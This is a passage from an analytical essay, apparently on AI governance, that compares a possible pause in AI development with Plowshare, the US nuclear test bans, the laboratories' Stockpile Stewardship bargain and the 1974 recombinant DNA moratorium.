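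Sedan, the best-known Plowshare shot, had an obvious civil purpose, which was to test whether nuclear explosives could dig harbours and canals. On 6 July 1962 the AEC exploded a 104-kiloton device under loose sediment at the Nevada Test Site, leaving a crater roughly 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep. The AEC collected data on crater size, radiological safety, ground shock and air blast. Canal engineers needed these measurements, but military planners could also use the shock and blast data. The explosion released a large amount of radioactivity into the air, and fallout drifted well beyond the test site, so civil projects had a real need for cleaner devices, as the military did.

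The Department of Energy lists a purpose for each of the 27 Plowshare nuclear tests, which can be grouped as follows.

| Stated purpose | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developing devices | 15 | Tornillo (1963), to produce a clean explosive for excavation |
| Excavation | 6 | Sedan (1962) |
| Gas extraction | 3 | Gasbuggy (1967) |
| Placing devices and studying underground effects | 2 | Handcar (1964), in carbonate rock |
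| Several purposes | 1 | Gnome (1961), for heat, isotopes, physics and device design |

More than half the tests were mainly about the explosive itself, so an exemption for "peaceful" explosions would have covered a great deal of work on bomb design unless its text excluded that work. These tests did not necessarily have a military motive, since several aimed to reduce fallout from excavation and others to produce heavy elements for research. The AEC announced most Plowshare yields in advance but withheld those of some device-development tests, the tests an outsider would have most wanted to check.

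### The request for an exception

Some people who wanted testing to stop supported an exception for peaceful explosions. At the August 1958 meeting, Dulles proposed suspending all nuclear explosions except peaceful ones under international supervision. Donald Quarles of the Defense Department also wanted to keep testing weapons too small for the planned monitoring system to detect reliably.

The exception met objections within days. On 19 August McCone asked Eisenhower to allow fully contained underground explosions for peaceful purposes, open to United Nations inspection. He mentioned extracting oil from Canada's Athabasca sands and producing heat in underground salt. Eisenhower said he had been looking for a way to allow this, but the diplomat James Wadsworth had warned that it would deprive the United States of the political gains it sought, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum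 of Conference with the President*. At another meeting that month, Eisenhower said that ruling out peaceful explosions was causing "a great deal of difficulty in our own government". Christian Herter, the under secretary of state, replied that some scientists thought an exception would let the Soviet Union cheat, according to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*.

McCone did not get his exception during the moratorium, and Teller was asking for much more. In a message of 29 August, *TWX to General Starbird*, Teller (1958) argued that an explosion releasing no more nuclear energy than its chemical explosive should count as an experiment, not a weapons test. He also wanted permission for militarily significant explosions of up to at least 100 tons, which he thought no realistic monitoring system could identify, and for further underground shots to study detection. Each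 request had a technical argument behind it, and the detection problem was real, but together they would have allowed Livermore to keep exploding nuclear devices for several declared reasons.

The laboratory kept pressing over the wording of a treaty. Notes on official files from the following spring, which open with the Air Force's *Readiness Report, 1 April 1959*, describe a draft article on peaceful explosions. The article would have required a country to give four months' notice of an explosion's date, place, purpose and expected yield. Brown identified a real conflict between the treaty's limits and the programme's purpose when he complained that the draft would still obstruct cratering shots, the most obvious peaceful use, because it appeared to require containment underground.

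According to an Office of the Historian record, McCone told Eisenhower at a later meeting during the moratorium that Gnome, the first planned Plowshare explosion, needed a year of preparation and a public announcement. Eisenhower objected that this would almost amount to telling the world he had given up on a test ban within a year. He still agreed, provided they announced that foreign observers were welcome and that he would make the final decision to fire. McCone thought the announcement would usefully prod the Soviets. He also said it was getting harder to hold the laboratories together, particularly Livermore, which had a strong interest in Plowshare. One project could therefore serve a civil purpose, put pressure on the Soviets and help the laboratories keep their staff.

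In May 1960 Teller presented Plowshare to Eisenhower and members of his Cabinet. Wilson, an AEC commissioner, then urged Teller to stress in testimony to a Senate committee that the programme was "practically stymied" unless testing resumed, at least for this purpose. The testing moratorium had stopped Plowshare, and this had become an argument against the moratorium.

### What the 1963 treaty permitted

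The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, and President Kennedy ordered American tests to restart "in the laboratory and underground with no fall-out" (Lombard, *Plowshare*, 1961). The Gnome test followed in December. Its designers expected the explosion to stay contained, but radioactive gas escaped from the shaft within minutes, in front of several hundred spectators, including guests from 13 countries.

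Kennedy's negotiators wanted a new treaty to allow peaceful nuclear explosions, but in Moscow in July 1963 they gave up that provision in return for a clause allowing countries to withdraw. The resulting Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground explosions, whatever their purpose, only if no radioactive debris crossed the borders of the country conducting them.

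The debris rule left contained gas projects largely unrestricted but made excavation difficult, since a cratering explosion throws material into the air. The AEC read the rule as barring only radioactivity above internationally accepted standards. In 1965 a 4.3-kiloton cratering shot called Palanquin sent debris about 2,500 metres above an unexpected crater, and the cloud nearly drifted into Canada. That same year, Japan and the United States detected radioactivity over Japan from Chagan, a shot in the Soviet Union's own programme of peaceful explosions. The United States complained, then let the matter drop. Both governments were running programmes that might breach the rule, so neither had much reason to enforce it strictly.

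### Why Plowshare ended

Excavation was the first peaceful use of nuclear explosions to fail. Project Chariot, a plan to blast a harbour in north-west Alaska, met opposition from the Inupiat residents of Point Hope, who lived 48 kilometres away and hunted caribou on the land. Ecologists confirmed that radioactivity passed from lichen to caribou and then to people. Planners of a new Central American canal estimated that up to 30,000 people might have to leave their homes. In 1970 the federal commission studying the canal advised the government not to base its decisions on nuclear excavation becoming available.

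Gas extraction had a more definite customer. The Gasbuggy, Rulison and Rio Blanco projects set off nuclear explosions between 1967 and 1973 to fracture rock so that more gas would flow out. Private companies agreed to pay 90% of Rulison's $6.5 million cost and paid 85% of Rio Blanco's $8.9 million. Rulison's well produced as much gas in a month as the region would otherwise have produced in six years, but the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the AEC would not allow its sale. At Rio Blanco, the three explosions failed to form a single connected cavity. Pell reports that none of the projects earned its industrial partner any money.

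By 1974 the government and companies had invested about $82 million in nuclear gas extraction. The Department of Energy estimates that 25 years of production would recover only 15–40% of this, or roughly $12–33 million. Engineers were also developing non-nuclear ways to fracture rock. The department dates Plowshare's end to fiscal year 1975, while Pell puts it in 1977. The programme ended because its products were contaminated, were too expensive and had little public support, not because a treaty forbade them.

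Plowshare preserved people, budgets and political support through almost three years without nuclear tests, but there is little evidence that it could have sustained nuclear explosions under a comprehensive ban. During the moratorium, the restriction its supporters most wanted to get around, the AEC set off no Plowshare nuclear explosions. It kept the programme alive with plans, ecological surveys and chemical explosives, including 122 detonations in one series of ditching experiments. After 1961 the weapons laboratories could test underground openly, so they no longer needed a civil purpose to explode a device. The programme's long life can therefore mislead readers about what an alternative use achieves.

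Customers could also refuse natural gas from Project Plowshare, and no government ever bought a canal dug with nuclear explosives. AI developers, by contrast, already have paying users for medical, scientific and programming models. A developer's alternative-use proposal would probably not fail for lack of demand, so leaders could not count on the market to end it.

### The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty

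Arms negotiators still had to deal with peaceful explosions after the United States had lost interest in them. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but the limit would have meant little if a country could set off a larger explosion and call it peaceful. The ministry that built Soviet nuclear weapons had a large part in writing the rules that restricted it. According to Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, one of its deputy ministers led the Soviet delegation that negotiated the treaty, which also included the deputy minister in charge of the weapons complex.

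The two governments then spent 18 months negotiating the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which they signed in May 1976. The U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* states that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of a peaceful device and that of a weapon. The negotiators therefore set the same 150-kiloton limit for individual peaceful explosions as for weapons tests, so the label mattered less. A group of explosions could total more than 150 kilotons, up to 1,500, only if inspectors could identify and measure each one separately.

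For some larger explosions, inspectors could place instruments near the device to track the shock front through the rock and calculate the yield from its speed. The treaty also set a minimum depth in metres of 30 × *Y*^(1/3.4), where *Y* is the planned yield in kilotons, or about 131 metres for a 150-kiloton device. Inspectors could check these rules by measuring an explosion's size and position, without having to prove anyone's intentions.

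An agreed statement closed another gap by excluding the development of nuclear explosives from "peaceful applications". Countries had to carry out that work at weapons test sites, where it counted as weapons testing. By this definition, the 15 device-development tests in the table would all have been weapons tests. Verification disputes kept both treaties from entering into force until 1990 (Pifer 2024, *The logic for US ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

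Equal limits could not solve the problem under a complete ban on weapons tests, because the permitted yield for weapons would be zero and any peaceful explosion would give the country conducting it an advantage. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed such a ban from 1977, the Soviet Union at first wanted to exempt its peaceful programme. In November 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to suspend peaceful explosions alongside a ban on weapons tests. The negotiators then worked on a moratorium that would last until they found an acceptable way to conduct peaceful explosions, but the talks ended in 1980 without a treaty. The Soviet programme delayed agreement on one point but was not the only obstacle to a ban.

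The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its members may later consider allowing peaceful ones, but only by consensus and through an amendment that rules out any military benefit. Corden (2024), in *More on nuclear treaties*, thinks that condition is impossible to meet.

### A pretext or a sincere project?

The suspicion that weapons scientists devised Plowshare to block a test ban rests mostly on the conduct of Teller and the AEC's leaders. Teller promoted clean bombs while ban talks were under way and tried to get several other kinds of explosion permitted. *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1958) records that in December 1958 he told the AEC's former chairman that the Geneva negotiations would produce an agreement seriously harmful to the United States. Wilson's advice in 1960 shows that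 an AEC commissioner deliberately used Plowshare to argue for renewed testing. But this evidence shows more about how they used the programme than about why others invented it.

There is good evidence that many Plowshare scientists believed in the program. Brown's idea came from a canal crisis, and he later complained that the draft treaty would prevent cratering, which was necessary for building canals but not for much weapons development. Milo Nordyke, a Livermore physicist who worked on Sedan, still described the plans as serious engineering decades later in The World's *Can a nuclear explosion be peaceful?* (2017), though such recollections can be self-flattering. Plowshare tests ran for 12 years after weapons testing resumed, which is harder to explain if the program was a pretext, especially since private companies risked their own money. But some of that persistence could have come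 from bureaucratic habit or a wish to have an exemption ready for the next ban.

The two explanations predict different behaviour when civil and military benefits diverge. If scientists mainly wanted canals, we would expect them to have accepted older, less secret devices and close inspection wherever these were adequate. We would also expect them to have compared nuclear digging with ordinary machinery early on, and to have supported a weapons ban once it allowed their projects. If they were looking for a way around the ban, we would expect them to have insisted on new designs, resisted inspection and opposed the ban even with an exception. Teller's wider demands fit the second pattern. Brown's position on cratering fits the first, while the general wish for cleaner devices fits both. The most useful additional evidence would be private cost estimates from 1957 and 1958, or a record of Livermore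 turning down an offer to dig with an old design. Based on the documents described here, Plowshare probably began as a sincere project and became a convenient argument against the ban for some of its most powerful supporters.

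## Historical case: the capabilities US weapons laboratories kept under test bans

Besides promoting Plowshare, the American weapons laboratories responded to each proposed test ban by asking for the staff, equipment and experiments needed to maintain warheads and resume testing. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Livermore designed the nuclear parts of US warheads, and Sandia, with sites near both, designed the electronics. Presidents and senators relied on the laboratories to judge whether the weapons would still work without tests, which gave the directors room to bargain. The laboratories kept most of their testing in 1963, then gave up nuclear explosions altogether in 1993 in exchange for money and new machines.

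### The moratorium of 1958–61

The moratorium that began in October 1958 was informal and had no inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. Meanwhile, the laboratories went on designing warheads. Los Alamos also secretly ran a few dozen hydronuclear experiments, in which chemical explosive compresses so little nuclear material that fission releases less energy than a pound of TNT. Designers wanted to know whether an accident that set off the chemical explosive could cause a nuclear explosion. That was a good reason for the experiments, but they were also close to what Teller had requested in August 1958, an exception for explosions with very small nuclear yields. The public thought nuclear testing had stopped completely and did not know about this exemption.

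Two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States exploded a device underground in Nevada. American atmospheric tests did not resume until April 1962 because they required a large force of ships, aircraft and instruments in the Pacific. In a televised address that March, President Kennedy rejected another moratorium with the laboratories on permanent standby. He said that top scientists in a free society would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never take place.

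In *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, Livermore managers Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) warned that weapon scientists' judgement might deteriorate within three to five years without tests, "as we found" in the 1958–61 moratorium. But that moratorium lasted less than three years, so it could not have shown what happens after five. The fast return to underground testing also suggests that the laboratories had kept much of their ability, although a laboratory could fire a device quickly without being able to design a good one.

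### Four safeguards for the 1963 treaty

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, told the Senate that they would support the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which left underground testing legal, if the government accepted four safeguards:

- a comprehensive, aggressive and continuing programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories, with research that would attract and keep good scientists
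- the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty or national security required them
- better ways to detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Before the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, Kennedy assured senators in writing that the government would keep its weapons laboratories and a standby force for atmospheric tests, work on detecting violations, and test aggressively underground. The detection work helped to enforce the treaty but also gave the laboratories more to do. The promise of underground testing had the largest effect, because it committed the government to making full use of what the treaty still allowed.

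The 1963 test ban treaty greatly reduced fallout, a main public complaint about testing, but weapons design continued. The United States carried out 15 underground tests in 1958, 57 in 1962, and an average of about 46 a year from 1964 to 1968. Total testing fell more sharply from its 1962 level, because that year had also included 39 atmospheric tests, but the annual total after the treaty was still nearly twice the average for 1951–58, when the country tested mostly above ground. By 1992, 828 underground tests and 100 atmospheric ones had taken place in Nevada, according to figures Senator Jacky Rosen gave in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy* (2026).

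### The laboratory directors and President Carter

A laboratory can also prepare for a restriction by rushing to finish work before the restriction takes effect. Before the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests began, Livermore compressed the normal four-year development of several high-yield weapons into two years, according to a statement by its director, Roger Batzel, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977). An AI developer that knew the date of a future training cap would have the same reason to rush.

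President Carter wanted to ban all nuclear tests. In March 1977 Congressman Jack Kemp asked Batzel and Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, what a complete ban would do. Agnew doubted that the United States could keep enough weapons designers for more than a few years. He was less worried about existing warheads, which he expected to last at least ten years unchanged if the laboratories had ample money, unrestricted materials and adequate non-nuclear tests. Many supporters of a ban wanted to stop new designs, so the loss Agnew feared most was partly what they hoped to achieve. He opposed any further limit on testing without large cuts in Soviet nuclear and conventional forces.

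Batzel expected the most skilled people to leave, especially the younger ones. He thought that those who stayed, without test results to check their judgment against, would eventually fail to notice that they were becoming incompetent. The concern is reasonable in any experimental field but difficult to disprove. If scientists under a ban said they were still confident in the weapons, Batzel could have taken that as another sign of decline.

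Agnew and Batzel met Carter in June 1978, together with Energy Secretary James Schlesinger. Agnew later claimed that the two directors had changed the president's mind. The United States had at first sought a ban without a time limit, but that year it reduced its proposal to five years and later to three. Carter had approved the five-year version in May, before the meeting. In August Norris Bradbury, who had directed Los Alamos for 25 years, wrote to Carter to contradict the directors. He and two other senior weapons physicists, Carson Mark and Richard Garwin, thought that the laboratories could keep the stockpile reliable without nuclear tests.

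Kincade, in *Banning nuclear tests*, gave other reasons for the retreat: the administration doubted that the Senate would approve the treaty, opponents of limits on the military lobbied hard, and Carter failed to build public support. Kincade also observed that the debate had moved from whether the United States could catch Soviet cheating to whether its own weapons would remain reliable. This helped the directors, who were the leading authorities on reliability. They probably made Carter more cautious, but Agnew overstated their influence. The talks continued for two more years, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 the Senate was very unlikely to approve any resulting agreement.

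### Two reports from Livermore in 1987

In March 1987 five congressmen and Senator Edward Kennedy sought a second opinion from someone with access to the secret data. They asked Batzel to let Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, study whether past faults proved that nuclear tests were necessary, and whether the laboratories could instead rely on inspection, non-nuclear tests and remanufacture (rebuilding old warheads). Batzel gave Kidder access to the material, but he also had George Miller, his associate director for defence systems, prepare a separate report.

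Miller and his two co-authors concluded that tests were necessary. One-third of the weapon designs deployed since 1958 had later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems, and in three-quarters of those cases a nuclear test had revealed the problem. Miller and his co-authors thought that experienced staff could manage without tests for a few years but not for longer. They acknowledged that designers had fixed most stockpile problems without a nuclear test, but attributed this to judgement gained from earlier tests.

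Kidder disagreed, concluding that the existing weapons deserved high confidence and were robust enough to rebuild without nuclear proof tests. He blamed many of the earlier faults on designs that had entered service without thorough testing, so he expected well-tested modern warheads to fail less often. Miller and colleagues objected that no weapon is ever thoroughly tested, because no budget would cover every combination of age, temperature and delivery conditions.

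Kidder's testimony is stronger because he worked for the laboratory whose managers he contradicted. He knew the subject and had no obvious professional incentive to reach that conclusion. Miller and colleagues relied partly on a University of California advisory committee's review, which they considered deeper than any other independent study. But the university ran both design laboratories under contract, so its committee wasn't fully disinterested either.

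Miller and colleagues also listed measures that would help if Congress imposed stricter limits anyway. They wanted more nuclear tests beforehand, as in a plan Carter approved in principle in 1980 but never submitted to Congress. They also asked for larger facilities for non-nuclear implosions, a fusion research facility and more advanced computing, though they argued that none of this could fully replace nuclear tests. Six years later the laboratories accepted a halt to testing in return for much the same equipment.

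### Ageing, remanufacture and reliability

A modern warhead works in two stages. In the primary, chemical explosive squeezes a hollow plutonium shell, called a pit, until a fission chain reaction begins. The reaction heats deuterium and tritium gas inside the pit until the gas fuses, releasing neutrons that cause much more fission. Energy from the primary then sets off the secondary, which supplies most of the yield. If the primary is too weak, the secondary may fail.

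Warheads deteriorate in storage. Explosives and plastics change chemically, metals corrode, and half of any tritium decays in about 12 years. Technicians can find many of these changes by taking warheads apart, and they routinely replace the tritium. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether factories could replace other parts without changing how the weapon performed.

Miller and colleagues argued that exact copies of warheads were impossible because suppliers close, new health rules forbid old processes, and factory workers rely on unwritten knowledge. Two recently manufactured warheads, the W84 and a remanufactured W68, had produced lower yields than their designers predicted, and the designers still could not explain either shortfall. These cases support the argument that small production changes matter. But they also weaken the claim that experience with tests makes judgement reliable,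 because designers with plenty of that experience had made the wrong predictions.

Weapons scientists later expressed the problem as a ratio, *M*/*U*. *M* is the margin, which is the primary's expected yield minus the lowest yield that would set off the secondary. *U* is the uncertainty in that margin. The weapon should work as long as the ratio stays comfortably above 1. With a hypothetical margin of 3 kilotons and an uncertainty of 1 kiloton, the ratio is 3. If ageing reduced the primary's yield by 1 kiloton, the ratio would fall to 2. A nuclear test can reduce the uncertainty, but so can better simulations and non-nuclear experiments. Engineers can also increase the margin.

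They did this by putting more deuterium and tritium into existing warheads, according to the physicist Frank von Hippel (2019), in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*. The laboratories had wanted to design new "reliable replacement warheads" with wider margins, because they thought American weapons were too finely optimised to last without tests. That idea survived until 2008, when most of the US nuclear weapons establishment believed it understood the existing designs well enough to keep them reliable indefinitely without tests. Kidder's view has therefore held up better than Miller's, although the US has not exploded a warhead since 1992 to check, and the laboratories had the help of decades of expensive research that neither man could have assumed in 1987.

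### The 1992 law and O'Leary's review

The House of Representatives voted in 1986, 1987 and 1988 to cut off money for most nuclear tests, but the Senate did not agree. The proposal became easier to defend after the Soviet Union announced another moratorium in October 1991. The following year, Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell won a 68 to 26 vote for a halt to testing. *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (Cortright, 2025) reports that sponsors attached the measure to a spending bill that included important funding for Texas, President George H. W. Bush's home state. Bush reluctantly signed the bill on 2 October 1992.

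The law stopped testing for nine months, then allowed up to 15 tests before 30 September 1996. After that date, the United States had to stop completely if other countries had stopped. Britain, which had no test site, could take part in up to three of the 15 tests. The law also limited the purpose of these tests. A safety test had to be for adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead, and a reliability test required the president to certify that it was vital to national security.

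In spring 1993 the laboratories sought approval for all 15 tests: six for Livermore, six for Los Alamos and three for Britain. Because Livermore and Los Alamos had equal shares, the laboratories seem to have divided up an allowance, although each test may have had some technical value. Clinton's new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, had no background in nuclear weapons, and her staff were astonished when she declined to approve the tests until she had learned more. Her department invited four outsiders to meet the laboratory directors. The four were Kidder, who had since retired, von Hippel, Schlesinger and the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell.

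The only new safety feature the laboratories proposed was to equip the Navy's missile warheads with insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. The Navy had already rejected this because heavier warheads would reduce the missiles' range. Other proposed tests would widen performance margins, fill gaps in basic physics or examine the kinds of device other countries might build. The laboratories also wanted to test each existing weapon type to confirm that it still worked, but did not appear to have specific doubts about any of them. Kidder and von Hippel were sceptical that the requests met the law's conditions.

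Drell wanted the tests for political reasons. He thought the laboratory directors would not support a permanent treaty without them, and that the Senate would not approve one without the directors' support. Schlesinger wanted Britain to be able to test, and argued that if Britain tested, the United States should too. Preparations for one British test were far advanced, with a 1,600-foot hole already drilled in Nevada. If O'Leary had accepted either argument, she would have approved tests for purposes the law did not recognise.

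O'Leary was not persuaded. As von Hippel remembers it, Sandia's director, Al Narath, then told her that the laboratories could accept her view if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing. The exact wording is uncertain, because von Hippel wrote this 26 years later and had argued on O'Leary's side, but the government did make a bargain of this kind afterwards. The directors could have appealed to Congress or the White House, but President Clinton and large majorities in both houses supported a ban. Clinton sided with O'Leary even though the secretaries of defence and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all opposed her conclusion.

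On 3 July 1993 Clinton said the weapons were safe and reliable and announced that he would extend the moratorium. He accepted that more tests would bring some improvements, but thought testing would encourage other countries to test. He said that if another country broke the moratorium, he would order preparations for American tests and ask Congress to approve them. China tested that October, but the United States did not resume testing.

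### Stockpile Stewardship

The Stockpile Stewardship programme replaced nuclear explosions with simulations, non-nuclear experiments and regular inspection. Victor Reis, who moved from the Pentagon to run the Energy Department's weapons work, developed it with the laboratories' leaders. Von Hippel joined the White House science office in September 1993 and found a national security official holding the government's budget office to a minimum weapons budget of $3.6 billion a year. The official also insisted that the laboratories have great freedom in spending it. Halperin's observation that organisations value control as well as money helps explain why this arrangement appealed to the laboratories.

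Each director named investments his laboratory needed for him to support a permanent ban. These investments and the programme's other main tools each gave scientists some of the information they had previously obtained from explosions.

| Facility or activity | Laboratory | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | Livermore | 192 lasers compress pellets of frozen deuterium and tritium, producing fusion on a tiny scale |
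| Dual Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility | Los Alamos | X-ray films, from two angles, of test implosions inside a containment sphere |
| Microsystems complex | Sandia | Research on small components, including electronics for warheads |
| Large parallel computers | Los Alamos and Livermore | Detailed simulations of implosions |
| Subcritical experiments | Los Alamos and Livermore | Data on compressed plutonium, without a self-sustaining chain reaction |

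The National Ignition Facility was the most expensive of the directors' projects, at $3.5 billion. Some officials in the Clinton administration had thought Livermore redundant after the Cold War, and von Hippel believes the facility saved the laboratory. Livermore therefore had an institutional reason to want the facility, whatever its scientific value. Von Hippel noted in 2019 that it had not yet produced more fusion energy than its lasers delivered. It first did so in 2022. The lasers deliver about two megajoules per shot, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate in May 2026 that the facility had since produced a record 8.6 megajoules in one shot.

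Spending on nuclear weapons stopped falling in 1995, when the stewardship programme began, and by 2019 it was well above Cold War levels. The number of operational weapons had fallen by about 80% since the end of the Cold War. Von Hippel attributes the increase in spending partly to stewardship, but also to the wider failings of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for warheads, and perhaps to the companies that now run the laboratories for profit.

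### The dispute after Trump's 2025 order

The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 23 September 1992. On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had directed the Department of War (his new name for the Defense Department) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that it already does so in many non-explosive ways. Some listeners thought Trump meant missile tests. Within days Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the government was not planning nuclear explosions "at this time". Cortright estimated that preparing the Nevada site could take 18 months or more.

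In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the senior State Department official for arms control, told senators that the government had not decided what any testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out underground explosions, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). He repeated accusations that Russia and China had secretly carried out explosive tests, which both countries deny and some experts doubt, and argued that this put the United States at an intolerable disadvantage. *Experts* (Losey 2025) reported a concern that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up with its knowledge of weapons. Because the United States had already learned a great deal from more than 1,000 explosions, testing by all sides could help its rivals more.

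By this time the laboratories were providing evidence against new tests. At the May 2026 hearing, Senator Jack Reed said that their directors and the head of NNSA had certified for 25 consecutive years that there was no technical need to resume testing. Senator Rosen reminded NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, that at his confirmation hearing he had told her he would not advise testing. TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing* reported that Wright replied that the weapons were ready but the president might have "other reasons" for a test. Williams agreed that the decision was partly political and belonged to the president.

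Some people who trust the laboratories' judgement still want to keep the option of testing. Senator Deb Fischer said that the country should listen to the scientists but that it is "always good to be ready", according to Defense Daily's *Sen. Fischer Says ‘Listen To The Scientists’ But Be Ready To Test*. Such readiness doesn't breach the moratorium, but it makes testing cheaper and faster to resume.

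On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The charge was in a large cavity about 300 metres down, which can muffle an explosion's seismic waves, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Batzel had warned in 1977 that the Soviet Union could hide a test this way. The experiment used the old test site and some of its specialists' skills, and the results should make a test ban easier to enforce.

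Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, made another argument for testing that November. In Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026), he says that engineers no longer know how well phones, hospitals and weapons would survive a nuclear explosion, because their models date from when transistors were much larger. He is not confident that Anduril's own products would survive. Annual certification of the warheads does not address this concern, since it covers whether they work, not how they affect modern electronics. But his main example is an explosion in space, which the 1963 treaty forbids the United States to set off. An underground test could expose equipment to radiation, but it would not reproduce the electromagnetic effects of a space explosion over a wide area.

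### Did the concessions weaken the bans?

The safeguards Kennedy accepted to get the 1963 test ban treaty ratified undermined it if the aim was to stop the development of new weapons. They committed the government to a large programme of underground tests, which weapons designers used for almost three decades. If the main aim was to reduce fallout, the safeguards did little harm. They may also have won votes in the Senate, although the treaty passed with 14 more than it needed, so Kennedy might have been able to concede less.

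The 1993 bargain served the restriction much better. The laboratories kept their people and received new machines, but they stopped nuclear explosions. The halt has lasted through Chinese, French, Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests, several changes of party in the White House and, so far, a president who says he wants to test. Stewardship probably helped, because it gave the laboratories respected work that didn't require tests, which made them less dependent on ending the moratorium. It also gave their directors a reason to defend non-explosive methods, since reporting that only an explosion could settle a serious doubt would mean admitting that a very expensive programme had fallen short. Their annual certifications are therefore not entirely disinterested.

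The money did not secure the permanent treaty that Drell and Clinton wanted. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 50 of 54 Republicans voting against it. Doubts about maintaining warheads were only one of their objections. Some senators feared that rivals would cheat, which no laboratory budget could have prevented. It is also unclear whether the laboratories needed so much money to accept the halt, since they had few allies in 1993.

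Preserving the laboratories' skills also helped preserve their ability to develop weapons. In February 2026 Williams said that NNSA was "no longer defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and was concentrating on production (Wilden, 2026, *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform As Key*). He told the Senate in May that the computing power built for stewardship would let the agency move faster. The administration's 2027 budget requested about $35 billion for NNSA, including its work on naval reactors and nonproliferation. Test ban supporters who mainly wanted to prevent explosions could still call the bargain a success, but those who hoped that weapons design would gradually disappear could not.

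AI developers would find this bargain harder to copy. A nuclear explosion is a distinct event that instruments can often detect, and the laboratories could learn about old warheads without causing one. Smaller training runs at a paused AI company would be much closer to the restricted work. The order of events in 1993 may be easier to reproduce. O'Leary had a law with specific conditions and reviewers who could challenge the laboratories' claims. She discussed what the laboratories would receive only after they had failed to show that they needed the tests.

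## Historical comparison: biological research under a halt

Biological research needs less equipment than nuclear testing, and outsiders can seldom tell from a building what its staff are studying. In that respect it is closer to AI development. Biologists proposed one halt themselves in 1974, the Soviet Union secretly broke another, and the US government imposed a third in 2014 through its research grants.

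### The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–75

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing an experiment that could have put genes from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. A biologist at another laboratory telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made joining DNA much easier, and researchers at a conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the dangers. The Academy put Berg in charge.

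In July 1974, a committee of Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria or viruses. Other experiments could continue, although the committee wanted scientists to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. It admitted that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated, and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

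Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that everyone observed it despite widespread dismay. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. Neither source mentions inspections, and Berg was judging his own initiative. Some biologists had broken a smaller promise not long before. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had shared potentially hazardous viruses with researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them did not keep to it.

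Compliance with the moratorium was probably easier because the people asking for it had a lot to lose from it themselves. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed a leading method for joining DNA, both signed the letter. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama doubted the scope of the request but publicly pledged to stop experiments he was already doing. The list of deferred experiments was short, and the committee wanted an international meeting early the next year, so most researchers gave up little by waiting. Biologists also had little to gain from breaking the moratorium in secret, because scientists earned credit by publishing their work in enough detail for others to check. An AI company, by contrast, could still use a model it had trained in secret.

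Researchers also wanted to keep control of their field. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that lawyers at the international meeting told them less sympathetic people would step in if they were not careful themselves. Berg agrees that participants did not want others to set the rules.

### What the researchers received at Asilomar

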